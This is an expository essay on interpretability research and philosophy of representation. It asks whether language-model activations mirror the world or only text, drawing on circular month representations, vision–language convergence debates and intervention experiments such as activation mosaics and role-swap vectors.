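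Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. Number the N items in a cycle from 0 to N − 1, and let c_m be the entry for two items m steps apart. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a *circulant matrix*. If we multiply it by a wave that goes through k complete cycles, the entry at position x is

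Σ c_m cos(2πk(x + m)/N) = λ_k cos(2πkx/N), with λ_k = Σ c_m cos(2πkm/N),

where both sums run over m from 0 to N − 1. The sine terms cancel because m steps forward and m steps back have the same entry. Multiplication has only rescaled the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table and λ_k is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For the vectors to reproduce the table, item x must have the coordinates

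√(2λ_k/N) · (cos(2πkx/N), sin(2πkx/N))

in the plane that belongs to k. For k = 1, these points go once round a circle, in order.

Four words for the seasons make a small example, with invented entries.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Here λ₁ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the radius is √(2 × 0.9/4) = 0.67. Spring is at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The wave for k = 2 changes sign from each season to the next and has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3. It adds a third coordinate of 0.27 for spring and autumn and −0.27 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle in their vectors for months. The constant wave (k = 0) moves all four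 points equally, so it doesn't affect the distances.

The circle is the most prominent shape only if co-occurrence is symmetric and also declines as the interval grows, as it does for months. If we swap 0.4 and 0.1, so that opposite seasons occur together more often than neighbouring ones, the symmetry remains, but λ₁ falls to 0.6 and λ₂ rises to 1.2. The main direction then separates spring and autumn from summer and winter.

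### Tests on word vectors and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. In the resulting table, the entry for two months depended closely on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. Vectors computed from the counts put the months on a circle, although "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. Years don't wrap around, so the paper's theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, and the vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed one. For places, it predicts that the vectors' values along their main directions vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can recover a coordinate from a weighted sum of such values, which helps to explain why researchers can decode places and dates even from static embeddings.

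The language model Gemma 2 2B had similar geometry. Its activations for sentences such as "The month of the year is January" formed the predicted circle, and its activations for years formed an open curve. Along their main directions, its activations for 48 US states varied slowly across the map. The theory covers only static embeddings, so this agreement doesn't prove that Gemma's circle has the same cause. The comparison also relies largely on plots. But Karkada and colleagues estimated the parameters for months and years from the Wikipedia counts rather than from Gemma's activations, which makes the agreement more impressive.

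Context also matters in Gemma. When the prompt was only the word "May", the word's activation stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. In the full sentence, it moved towards its place over successive layers.

To test whether the circle simply records how often the months occur together, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. This changed at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their inner products nearly matched the original entries.

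The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Even a table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, whereas a table with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year affects how often many words occur. Its influence on the table grows with the number of seasonal words, so deleting a fixed number of entries makes little difference.

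### Computing with circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 about days and 143 about months.

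To test whether the models used the circles, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for the other day, so the position on the circle was nearly enough to determine which day the model counted from. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 problems about days and 10 about months, so a model can have the geometry without being able to do the task.

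Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying from the month question into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers in this direction gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

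The model does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe couldn't reliably find a calendar circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. The model represents the sum with circles, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 7 or 12.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the word for the starting day or month. The model may use the calendar circle to represent the starting point but not to do the addition. So finding that activations match the calendar, even in a way that affects the answer, doesn't show how the model calculates.

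Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift Mistral's activation for Monday towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

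Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The activations therefore preserve the cyclic order of the days, but the points between days don't seem to represent anything. They note that days of the week may be especially likely to produce separate states because there are only seven.

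Months and weekdays are also a poor choice for distinguishing the structure of the world from that of text. Their order is a human convention, which people maintain partly by writing about it. The arrangement of colours and places doesn't depend on what anyone writes.

### Colours and human judgements

Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose study Williams describes, gave the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the models' activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which the distance between two colours is meant to reflect how different they look to people. They found modest but statistically significant matches using two methods of analysis. Because the models had learned from text alone, the study became a standard example of perceptual structure in a system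 that can't perceive.

Word use alone can produce the match. If writers use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts, a model can place the two words near each other. Karkada and colleagues suggest that colour wheels in language models may have the same origin as the circle of months, though they tested only times and places.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* makes this explanation more plausible by reporting that people judge the similarity of sentences much as they judge the similarity of images. Descriptions evidently preserve much of what people find similar about scenes, so a model that has learned which descriptions resemble each other could match human judgements of the scenes without having seen any.

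### Agreement between vision and language models

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that models' representations converge on the statistical structure of that reality as the models grow and improve. Huh and colleagues reported that better language models have representations more similar to those of vision models.

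An experimenter can measure this kind of agreement by giving a set of images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then finding each item's nearest neighbours in both. If the image of a harbour is close to the images of a beach and a ferry, and the harbour's caption is close to the captions for those same two images, the models agree about the harbour.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* extends the hypothesis to brains. If brains also approximate the structure of reality, then models that get closer to that structure should also get closer to brains. Jiaang Li and colleagues found that larger language models match brain scans more closely, which fits this prediction. But larger models might also match more closely simply because they better capture how people use words.

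Several papers from 2026 dispute the measurements for vision and language. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original tests used small, sparse datasets in which each image had exactly one caption. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so the vision model and the language model will both pick it. With many cars in the set, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. The paper also reports that agreement between vision and language models stops rising for newer and stronger language models, and that richer captions don't close the gap.

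*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disagrees about the trend, finding that it continues for newer models when the captions are clean and informative. But it also warns that a model's depth and width can affect similarity scores, so the scores need suitable baselines. Depth presumably matters partly because deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best match. The trend may be real, but the paper still finds much less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

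Even among language models, agreement depends on the scale of comparison. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of RSA with adjustable weights for nearby and distant pairs of sentences. The models' representations matched closely in overall layout but less closely in each sentence's neighbours, a difference that a single score can hide.

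Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models would not close the remaining gap between vision and language representations. They found that no linear map aligns the existing representations, and they attribute this to the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about when networks that learn by relating two views of the same thing should fully agree. If images and texts depict the same world, and the paired views in each medium relate the same states of that world, then the two networks' solutions are identical apart from a rotation.

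Ordinary photographs and captions don't meet that condition. A caption usually leaves out the pose of a car and the direction of the light, and a photograph may not show the car's name or price. The theorem and the negative result are therefore easier to reconcile than they appear, because in both, agreement depends on what the data contain. The theorem's paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did, so scale isn't the only way to increase agreement.

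Even if two models agree with each other, they may both be wrong about the world. Many people believe that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles, but it is west. Two language models trained on those people's writing could both put Reno in the same wrong place. Shepard and Chipman faced the same problem with their two tasks, and needed the actual shapes of the states to solve it.

Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence about the world than agreement between two language models, because a vision model is unlikely to share errors that come from how words are used. But people choose what to photograph and write captions about what they notice, so images and text reflect some of the same human choices as well as the same world. Researchers still need to compare each model with measurements of the things it represents.

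### Williams on systems that only process text

Williams considers two rival explanations for a match between activations and the world. One is coincidence, as when the distances between states in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The other is that the match is an *artefact*, meaning that the system relies on a correspondence with text and its activations match the world only because text does.

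Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a stronger form of the worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands communicate by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It may reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

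Some philosophers reply that structural correspondence can supply the missing connection. Williams thinks this reply is incomplete, because the system's success at some task must also depend on the correspondence. A frog has to catch flies, but a text-only model only takes in and produces text. If its tasks involve only text, it is hard to see how its success could depend on a correspondence with anything else.

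Williams answers that a text task can still have an intermediate step that concerns the world. Suppose a model has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might first represent the real capitals and then adjust its answer to include the mistakes such a writer would make. The match between its representation and the world would then help it predict text, although accuracy about the world was never its goal. Williams claims only that this is possible. A model could also associate "Poland" with "Warsaw" without any such step.

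What counts as success also depends on the system's training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word. Williams decides which task a model has by asking what its training rewarded. Pre-training rewards predicting the word that came next, whether or not the text is true. Many chatbots undergo further training in which people compare answers for honesty and helpfulness, which favours some answers because of what they mean. Williams concludes that such models can have the task of giving true answers, which is another reason they might develop structures that match the world.

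The conclusion depends on the people who compare the answers. If they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward the answer "Sydney". Their judgements connect the model with the world, but through human beliefs, as text does. The connection is stronger when the people comparing answers check the facts. Williams limits his argument to text-only systems, and the original challenge doesn't apply in the same way to models that also process images or control robots.

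### When text mirrors the world

A network's activations can mirror both the structure of text and the structure of the world. If patterns of word use preserve the layout of cities, and activations preserve those patterns, then the activations also preserve the layout of the cities. Similarly, a photocopy of a map shows both the arrangement of ink on the original and the arrangement of the country.

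This chain is only as good as its links, however. Suppose distances in the text have a correlation of a with distances in the world and b with distances in the model. The correlation between the model and the world must then be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. If both are 0.6, the minimum is −0.28, so two moderate matches don't guarantee any match between the model and the world.

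The descriptions make different predictions where text differs from the world. Karkada and colleagues' curve for years has kinks around the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Time has no such kinks, so here the vectors reflect the text. Gemma also gives similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it processes years digit by digit. Neither a timeline nor the co-occurrence of years explains that pattern. The way the model divides up text is a third possible source of structure, which researchers can easily overlook.

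When an experimenter has tables of distances for the model, the world and the text, she can calculate how well the model matches the world once she holds the text constant. The *partial correlation* is

(r_MW − r_MT r_WT) / √((1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_WT²)),

where M, W and T stand for the model, the world and the text. Suppose the model's correlation with the map is 0.6 and the text's correlation with the map is 0.7. If the model's correlation with the text is 0.8, the partial correlation is only 0.09. If it is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.32, and the chosen measure of text leaves more of the match unexplained.

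Such a remainder doesn't show that the model has gone beyond text, because co-occurrence counts capture only a small part of what text contains. The sentence "Oslo lies north of Berlin" adds to the count for Oslo and Berlin, but the count doesn't record which city is further north. Anything a text-only model gets right about geography must come from text, so the claim that it "only mirrors text" is uninformative until someone specifies which statistics of text they mean. Researchers can then test the claim, as Barenholtz did by comparing language models with static embeddings.

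For the months, the deletion experiment rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the circle merely records how often pairs of months occur together. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the circle reflects the time of year, a common cause of many patterns in text. This is a reason to say that the vectors track something in the world, but they track it as English Wikipedia presents it. "December" is close to "ski", for example, although December is in summer in Sydney.

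Correlations can't show whether the match with the world explains a model's success. Williams proposes an experiment that uses cases where patterns in text differ from facts about the world. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to match the real country-capital pairs more closely, and separately adjust them to match the pairs that occur together most often. If the model relies on a representation of the real capitals, then at some layer the first change should improve its performance more than the second. For a model with only pre-training, Williams would measure performance by how well the model predicts text, even where the text is wrong.

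## Intervening to see whether the model uses the relations

A match between a network's activations and a map may have no effect on the network's answers. Williams illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and the differences among some of a person's neurons might happen to mirror a relation among things around her. But no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the match can't help her do anything. To find out whether a network uses a relation among its activations, an experimenter has to change the relation and check whether the network's answers change.

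### The exploitation condition

Philosophers broadly agree with Williams that a system must exploit a structural correspondence. He quotes a three-part version of this condition from Lee and Calder (2023). First, the system undertakes some task, such as finding its way to a goal. Second, the outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles that of the things relevant to the task, as a mental map resembles a maze. Third, the closer the resemblance, the better the system does.

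The usual example is the rat's place cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and they can also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route. Researchers have suggested that these sequences simulate possible routes, which would allow the rat to choose the shortest. If so, how well the rat plans depends on how closely the relations among the cells match those among places in the maze.

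Gładziejewski and Miłkowski turn the condition into an experiment, using James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, one variable causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided the change doesn't affect the second by any other route. Here the variables are the similarity between map and maze and how well the rat finds food. They imagine putting a rat in a maze it has learned and altering which place cells fire together, so that the map fits the maze less well. If the rat uses the similarity, it should get worse at finding food, and more so the larger the distortion. They expect this to hold only within a certain range, because a map with too much detail takes more resources to use and may predict new situations badly.

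Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's success depends on the similarity between the arrangement of its cells and the maze, not on the arrangement alone, even though the experimenter has changed only the rat's brain. They say the arrangement determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. If the experimenter also rebuilt the maze to fit the altered map, the rat would take different turns and still find the food.

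| | Original maze | Maze rebuilt to fit the altered map |
|---|---|---|
| Original place-cell map | Finds food | Gets lost |
| Altered place-cell map | Gets lost | Finds food |

The best evidence that a rat uses its map comes from altering the map and finding that the rat succeeds in a maze rebuilt to match. Almost any brain damage could make the rat get lost in the original maze, but damage is very unlikely to make it succeed in a new one. An experimenter can run a similar test on a language model by writing down, before she intervenes, which answers would be correct if the altered activations were accurate. If the model then gives those answers, that is much stronger evidence that it uses the relations than a fall in accuracy would be.

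### Changing a feature and changing a relation

Many interventions on language models change individual features. According to Williams, Meng and colleagues (2022) traced how particular activations affected a model's output but did not test whether the model was sensitive to relations between activations.

The four towns on a road illustrate the difference. Suppose the network that stores half of each town's position (0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5) has to say which of two towns is further along. If an experimenter adds 2 to B's activation, the network should answer that B is beyond C. This would show that B's activation affects its answer, but the network might be comparing the two towns or just answering "B" whenever B's activation is above 2.

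She can distinguish these by adding 2 to all four activations. This changes every town's stored position but not the differences between towns. A network that compares towns should give the same answers, while a network with a fixed threshold will wrongly put B beyond C.

In this example she changed the features and kept the relations. Changing the relations while keeping the features is impossible for positions on a road, because the positions determine the order. But the name "Alice" doesn't determine whose mother Alice is, so an experimenter might be able to change the family relations in a model without changing the names.

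Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose study Williams describes, intervened on a step between activations. When language models answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", so the models' processing is evidently sensitive to this step. However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams points out that a model might be sensitive to steps like this one without being sensitive to distances.

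Chen and colleagues (2023) tested geography more directly. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then moved each city's activation towards or away from the one the probe associated with its true coordinates. Moving activations away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already naming countries about as well as they could.

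This is close to the experiment on the rat, but Williams has two reservations. Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text. They also didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing a correspondence to word statistics. Because they moved one city at a time, the result doesn't show whether a model uses relations between cities or looks up a country from a single pair of coordinates.

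### Mosaics of activations

Qin, Cohen and Reddy changed relations without changing names in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They studied 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model read two statements about three entities and then answered a question, as in "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. Is Carol's grandmother Alice?" The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings such as age and height, networks of biological interactions, and equivalences. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that the prompt didn't state, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on associations with familiar names.

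The experimenters recorded the activations at every layer for each token in the two statements. They then built a *mosaic* by combining recordings from different prompts and had the model answer questions using the mosaic in place of its own activations. They ran each experiment 50 times with new names.

The first mosaic combined the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with a second one, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." Qin and colleagues replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If a model attaches relationships to people, Eve's activations should contain the information that her mother is Daisy. If it instead stores a family structure without names and attaches a name to each place in it, Eve should take Beth's place as Alice's daughter.

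The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice. They also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the experimenters had not changed the second "Beth", in the statement about Carol. This rules out two simpler explanations. A model that stored only the sequence of words would have "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve with Carol. Two separate mother–daughter pairs wouldn't connect them either. The stored structure must already include the fact that the daughter in the first statement is the mother in the second. Qin and colleagues call the name-free placeholder for each person a *symbol*. When they asked for the name of Alice's daughter, the model divided its probability between "Beth" and "Eve", as if both names belonged to one symbol.

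**Exchanging roles.** If names and symbols combine by addition, the activation for name n in role s is approximately

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s).

Subtracting the activations for one name in two roles then cancels the name:

a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_sym(s₂) − φ_sym(s₁).

Qin and colleagues estimated this *role-swap vector* from two prompts, one with Daisy as the grandmother and one with Daisy as the granddaughter. They added it to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, and the model then answered as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter. The method worked in most settings and models. The vector came from prompts about other people, so it could not have contained the answer "Alice" or "Carol".

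A model could store "Beth has daughter Carol" as a link and follow the links when someone asks about Carol's grandmother. Or it could give each person a location as it reads, such as placing Beth one generation below Alice and Carol one below Beth. It could then work out how Alice and Carol are related from their locations, as we can work out the distance between two cities from a map.

To decide between these, the experimenters used a second prompt that differed only in its first relationship: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They copied its activations from "has daughter" through "Carol" into the original prompt. If those activations record only a link from Beth to Carol, nothing relevant has changed, and the model should still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If they record a location, the model should now place Carol in Alice's generation, as her sister.

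The answers generally matched the prediction for links, across settings and models. Most exceptions came from family trees. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two prompts in Gemma 3 27B, some answers followed the prediction for locations, while others based on the same mosaic followed the prediction for links. The model also had trouble with a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship was the same in both prompts. This would make sense if Carol's location came from one prompt and Beth's from the other, since the two wouldn't fit together. Qin and colleagues suspect that the models store both links and locations, but don't know what determines which the models use.

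Using links takes little work when there are only three people and no path is longer than two steps. Coordinates would save more work on a long chain, so the result may not hold for larger structures. It also may not apply to structures that a model learned during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) warns against applying conclusions from graphs in a prompt to graphs in a model's weights.

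### When the preserved relation is retrieval

Language models pass information from earlier tokens to later ones through *attention*. At each layer, the model computes a *key* and a *value* from each earlier activation, and a *query* from the current one. The dot product of the query with a key determines how much of the corresponding value the current token receives.

According to Qin and colleagues, a model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" in three stages. It retrieves the symbol for the name "Beth", follows a link to the mother's symbol, and retrieves the name attached to that symbol. The first stage needs names in the keys, and the last needs names in the values. The researchers tested this by averaging keys or values over prompts with different names, which removes the information about names. Models could still answer when this information remained only in the keys of earlier layers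 and the values of later ones, but not the reverse. In Gemma 3 27B, keeping it in about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, was enough for the model to answer.

They could also make the model get a relation wrong in one direction only. After they replaced certain values at "Alice" with values from "Daisy", the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, which is inconsistent with the first answer.

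This kind of storage can satisfy the general form of Shepard's criterion. Let R(x, y) be "x is y's mother", and let S hold between two states when a query about the mother of the second retrieves the name attached to the first. If S holds exactly when R does, the model preserves the relation. But Alice's activation need not be closer to Beth's than to a stranger's, so comparing distances could miss the structure completely.

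However, retrieval is a riskier choice of relation than distance. It depends on the model's processing as well as its activations, and a researcher could define it so loosely that it means only "the model gives the right answer". Every model that answers correctly would then pass, even one that uses a lookup table. The mosaic experiments avoided this because each hypothesis specified which activations carried the relation and how moving them would change the answers.

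Distances are also constrained in ways that links are not. The distance from Oslo to Berlin always equals the distance from Berlin to Oslo, and moving Oslo on a map changes its distance to every other city consistently. The false memory shows that an experimenter can change a link in one direction without changing it in the other. A model that stores links may therefore preserve every relationship in its prompt without anything forcing its answers to be consistent with each other.

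### What attention adds

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that relations between activations represent relations between things only if some operation in the network uses them. A medium can vary in ways that the system's operations ignore, as neurons can vary in colour. Attention is such an operation because its dot products compare activations with one another. By contrast, he says, recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into one state, have no operation that computes relations between embeddings.

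The circle of months shows how a dot product could use a relation. Suppose the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each month's key is its position, and its query is that position rotated forward by 30 degrees. January's query then has a dot product of 1 with February's key, 0.87 with the keys for January and March, and −1 with August's. The same rotation picks out the next month from any starting month, so the operation depends only on the relation between months.

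*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in a language model that breaks text into lines of a fixed width. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the number that fit. It represents each count along a curve, and attention aligns the two curves to detect when the line is nearly full.

Mallory's argument shows that attention makes relations available, but not that a model uses any particular one. Attention also doesn't measure ordinary distance. The model multiplies the activations by learned matrices before taking the dot product, so activations that are far apart can still receive a high score. Networks without attention can also use relations, as long as they receive both items together. An experiment with family trees shows that an ordinary network can learn to compare two vectors.

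### Cones and cells

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained small networks to predict whether one member of the Kennedy family was descended from another. The networks learned a two-dimensional vector for each person. Networks trained from different random starting points arranged these vectors in equivalent ways. In each arrangement, a person's descendants are exactly the people whose vectors lie inside a cone that starts at that person's vector and has the same shape and direction for everyone. In suitable coordinates, this means both of a descendant's numbers are lower than the ancestor's.

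Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rose is at (5, 5), her sons John and Robert are at (4, 2) and (2, 4), and John's daughter Caroline is at (3, 1). Caroline is below John and Rose in both coordinates, but she isn't below Robert, because 3 is greater than 2. The arrangement gives every relationship correctly, yet John is closer to his brother (2.8) than to his mother (3.2), although he is descended only from his mother. Stretching either axis would change the distances without changing any answer, so the networks preserve an order rather than distances.

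In a later version of the paper, *Investigating Representation Universality*, Baek and colleagues looked for this arrangement in language models that answered questions about a family tree in the prompt. They trained a "cone probe" to isolate a tree-like subspace of the activations. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to verify that this subspace affected the answers. They validated the findings in five models, but concluded that it is hard to study how language models represent graphs when the true representation is unknown.

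Patching a subspace transfers all the information in it, whatever its shape, so a change in the answers doesn't by itself confirm the cone. A more specific test would move one person's activation to different points inside and just outside an ancestor's cone. Moves within the cone should leave the answer about that ancestor unchanged, and a move just outside it should reverse the answer. A cone is also a kind of coordinate system, whereas Qin and colleagues found mostly links. The two results may be compatible, because they saw the clearest signs of locations in family trees.

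Language models seem to represent the relations in longer texts as a grid. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B passages about several entities with several attributes each. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its cell in the grid is (2, 2). A linear map from a middle layer's activations predicted both numbers almost perfectly with only a few dimensions, and the activations formed a grid when plotted along the two main dimensions.

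They then asked the models to complete an analogy, such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" As they moved the activation for "Berlin" around the plane, "Berlin" scored highest as an answer inside its own cell, and its score fell smoothly outside it. When they shifted the relation index of the example in the question by one, the score of the original answer fell and that of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

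Disturbing activations in the plane of the grid greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random plane had little or no effect. A random plane is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it probably contains little that the model uses for anything. A better control would be a plane where the activations vary just as much but encode something else, such as the topic of the passage. The redirected answers are more convincing, because a general disruption wouldn't favour one particular wrong answer.

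This grid preserves the order of mention. Sean's cells are next to Jose's because the passage introduces Jose after Sean, not because of anything about the two men. Order of mention may also distinguish the symbols in the mosaic experiments. Qin and colleagues ruled out dependence on exact token positions by swapping the positional information for two names, which hardly changed the answers. But Alice was still the first person mentioned and Beth the second, so each symbol might mean only "first person" or "second person", with the family links stored separately. A model can evidently use a structure that mirrors the text and still answer correctly about the family the text describes.

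### Graphs learned from a prompt

Park and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt can rearrange a model's activations. They assigned ordinary words to the points of a graph, such as a square grid, and gave the model a long random walk, in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) summarises their main result, that the activations reproduce the graph's geometry after enough context. The choice of neighbours is arbitrary, so the model can't have learned the arrangement from its training text.

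*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* uses two scores to measure the change. The *Dirichlet energy* adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, so it falls as neighbours move closer together. The *distance correlation* measures how well distances between activations match distances on the graph. The second score is needed because the energy would also fall if all the activations shrank towards a single point.

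Models generally do well on both scores, but the paper concludes that they often can't use the resulting representations flexibly. It compares predictions made immediately after the random walk with predictions made after an instruction several tokens long. A model's activations may therefore pass a structure test, with a clear match between distances, while the model fails at tasks where that structure would help.

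This is less surprising in view of how easily such a geometry can arise. Suppose that "lamp", "river", "glove" and "piano" form a line, and that the model begins with a one-hot code. During the walk, each word's neighbours repeatedly appear just before it. If attention adds the neighbours' vectors to each word's own, the activations become:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
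| river | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| glove | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| piano | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Neighbours are now at most 1.41 apart, words two steps apart in the graph are 1.73 apart, and "lamp" and "piano" are 2 apart. Mixing adjacent words was enough to make the distances follow the graph, and no later computation needs to use the result.

Good predictions don't require the geometry either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same task with nine or sixteen nouns, and scores a model by the total probability it gives to valid neighbours. The paper indicates when a model could begin to succeed by copying. A model that finds an earlier "river" in the walk and repeats the word that followed it will always name a valid neighbour. To show that the predictions depend on the geometry, an experimenter would have to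 move the activation for "river" to another point on the graph and check whether the model then predicts that point's neighbours.

The effect of context on geometry also varies between tasks. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested whether the path of activations through a text becomes straighter as Gemma 2 models process more of it. It did so consistently for natural language and grids, but not for question answering or tasks taught through a few examples in the prompt. Rearranged activations are therefore not a general sign that a model has learned to solve the task in its prompt.

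### States that no text would produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the network for the four towns has an extra unit that switches on only when an activation exceeds 10. The towns' activations never exceed 3.5, so this unit stays off for every real input. An experimenter who sets B's activation to 20 will switch it on and may see a large change in the output, but she learns nothing from this about how the network normally compares towns.

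Some of the mosaics have this problem to a degree. After the first exchange, one symbol had the name "Eve" in the first statement and "Beth" in the second, a combination that no prompt of that form would produce. Dai and colleagues tested 10,000 points across their plane, many of which probably lie between the positions that real words occupy. The boundaries between cells show how the model responds at those points, but ordinary text may never produce a point near a boundary. The same may be true of the points that Gupta and colleagues tested halfway between two weekdays.

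It is safer to use states that the model does produce. An experimenter can copy a whole activation from another prompt, or check that an altered activation is about as close to recorded activations as those are to each other. For the role swap, she can check even more directly by running the model on "Carol has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Alice" and comparing Alice's activation there with the one she constructed by adding the role-swap vector.

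A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may store the same information twice. When Qin and colleagues removed names from Gemma's keys and values, they found stages at which the set they kept and the set they removed could each support the answers alone. Disabling only one set might leave performance unchanged, even if the model normally uses both.

Even when performance falls as predicted, the relations may not represent anything. Shea distinguishes structural representation from *organisation*, in which similar states represent similar things, as when similar firing rates represent similar numbers of items. Organisation makes some computations easier, such as addition, so scrambling the firing rates would cause errors. But the system might use each rate only to represent its own number, and never use the relation between two rates to represent a relation between two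 numbers. To test for structural representation, the experimenter needs a task whose answer depends on the relation, and an intervention such as shifting all four towns by the same amount.

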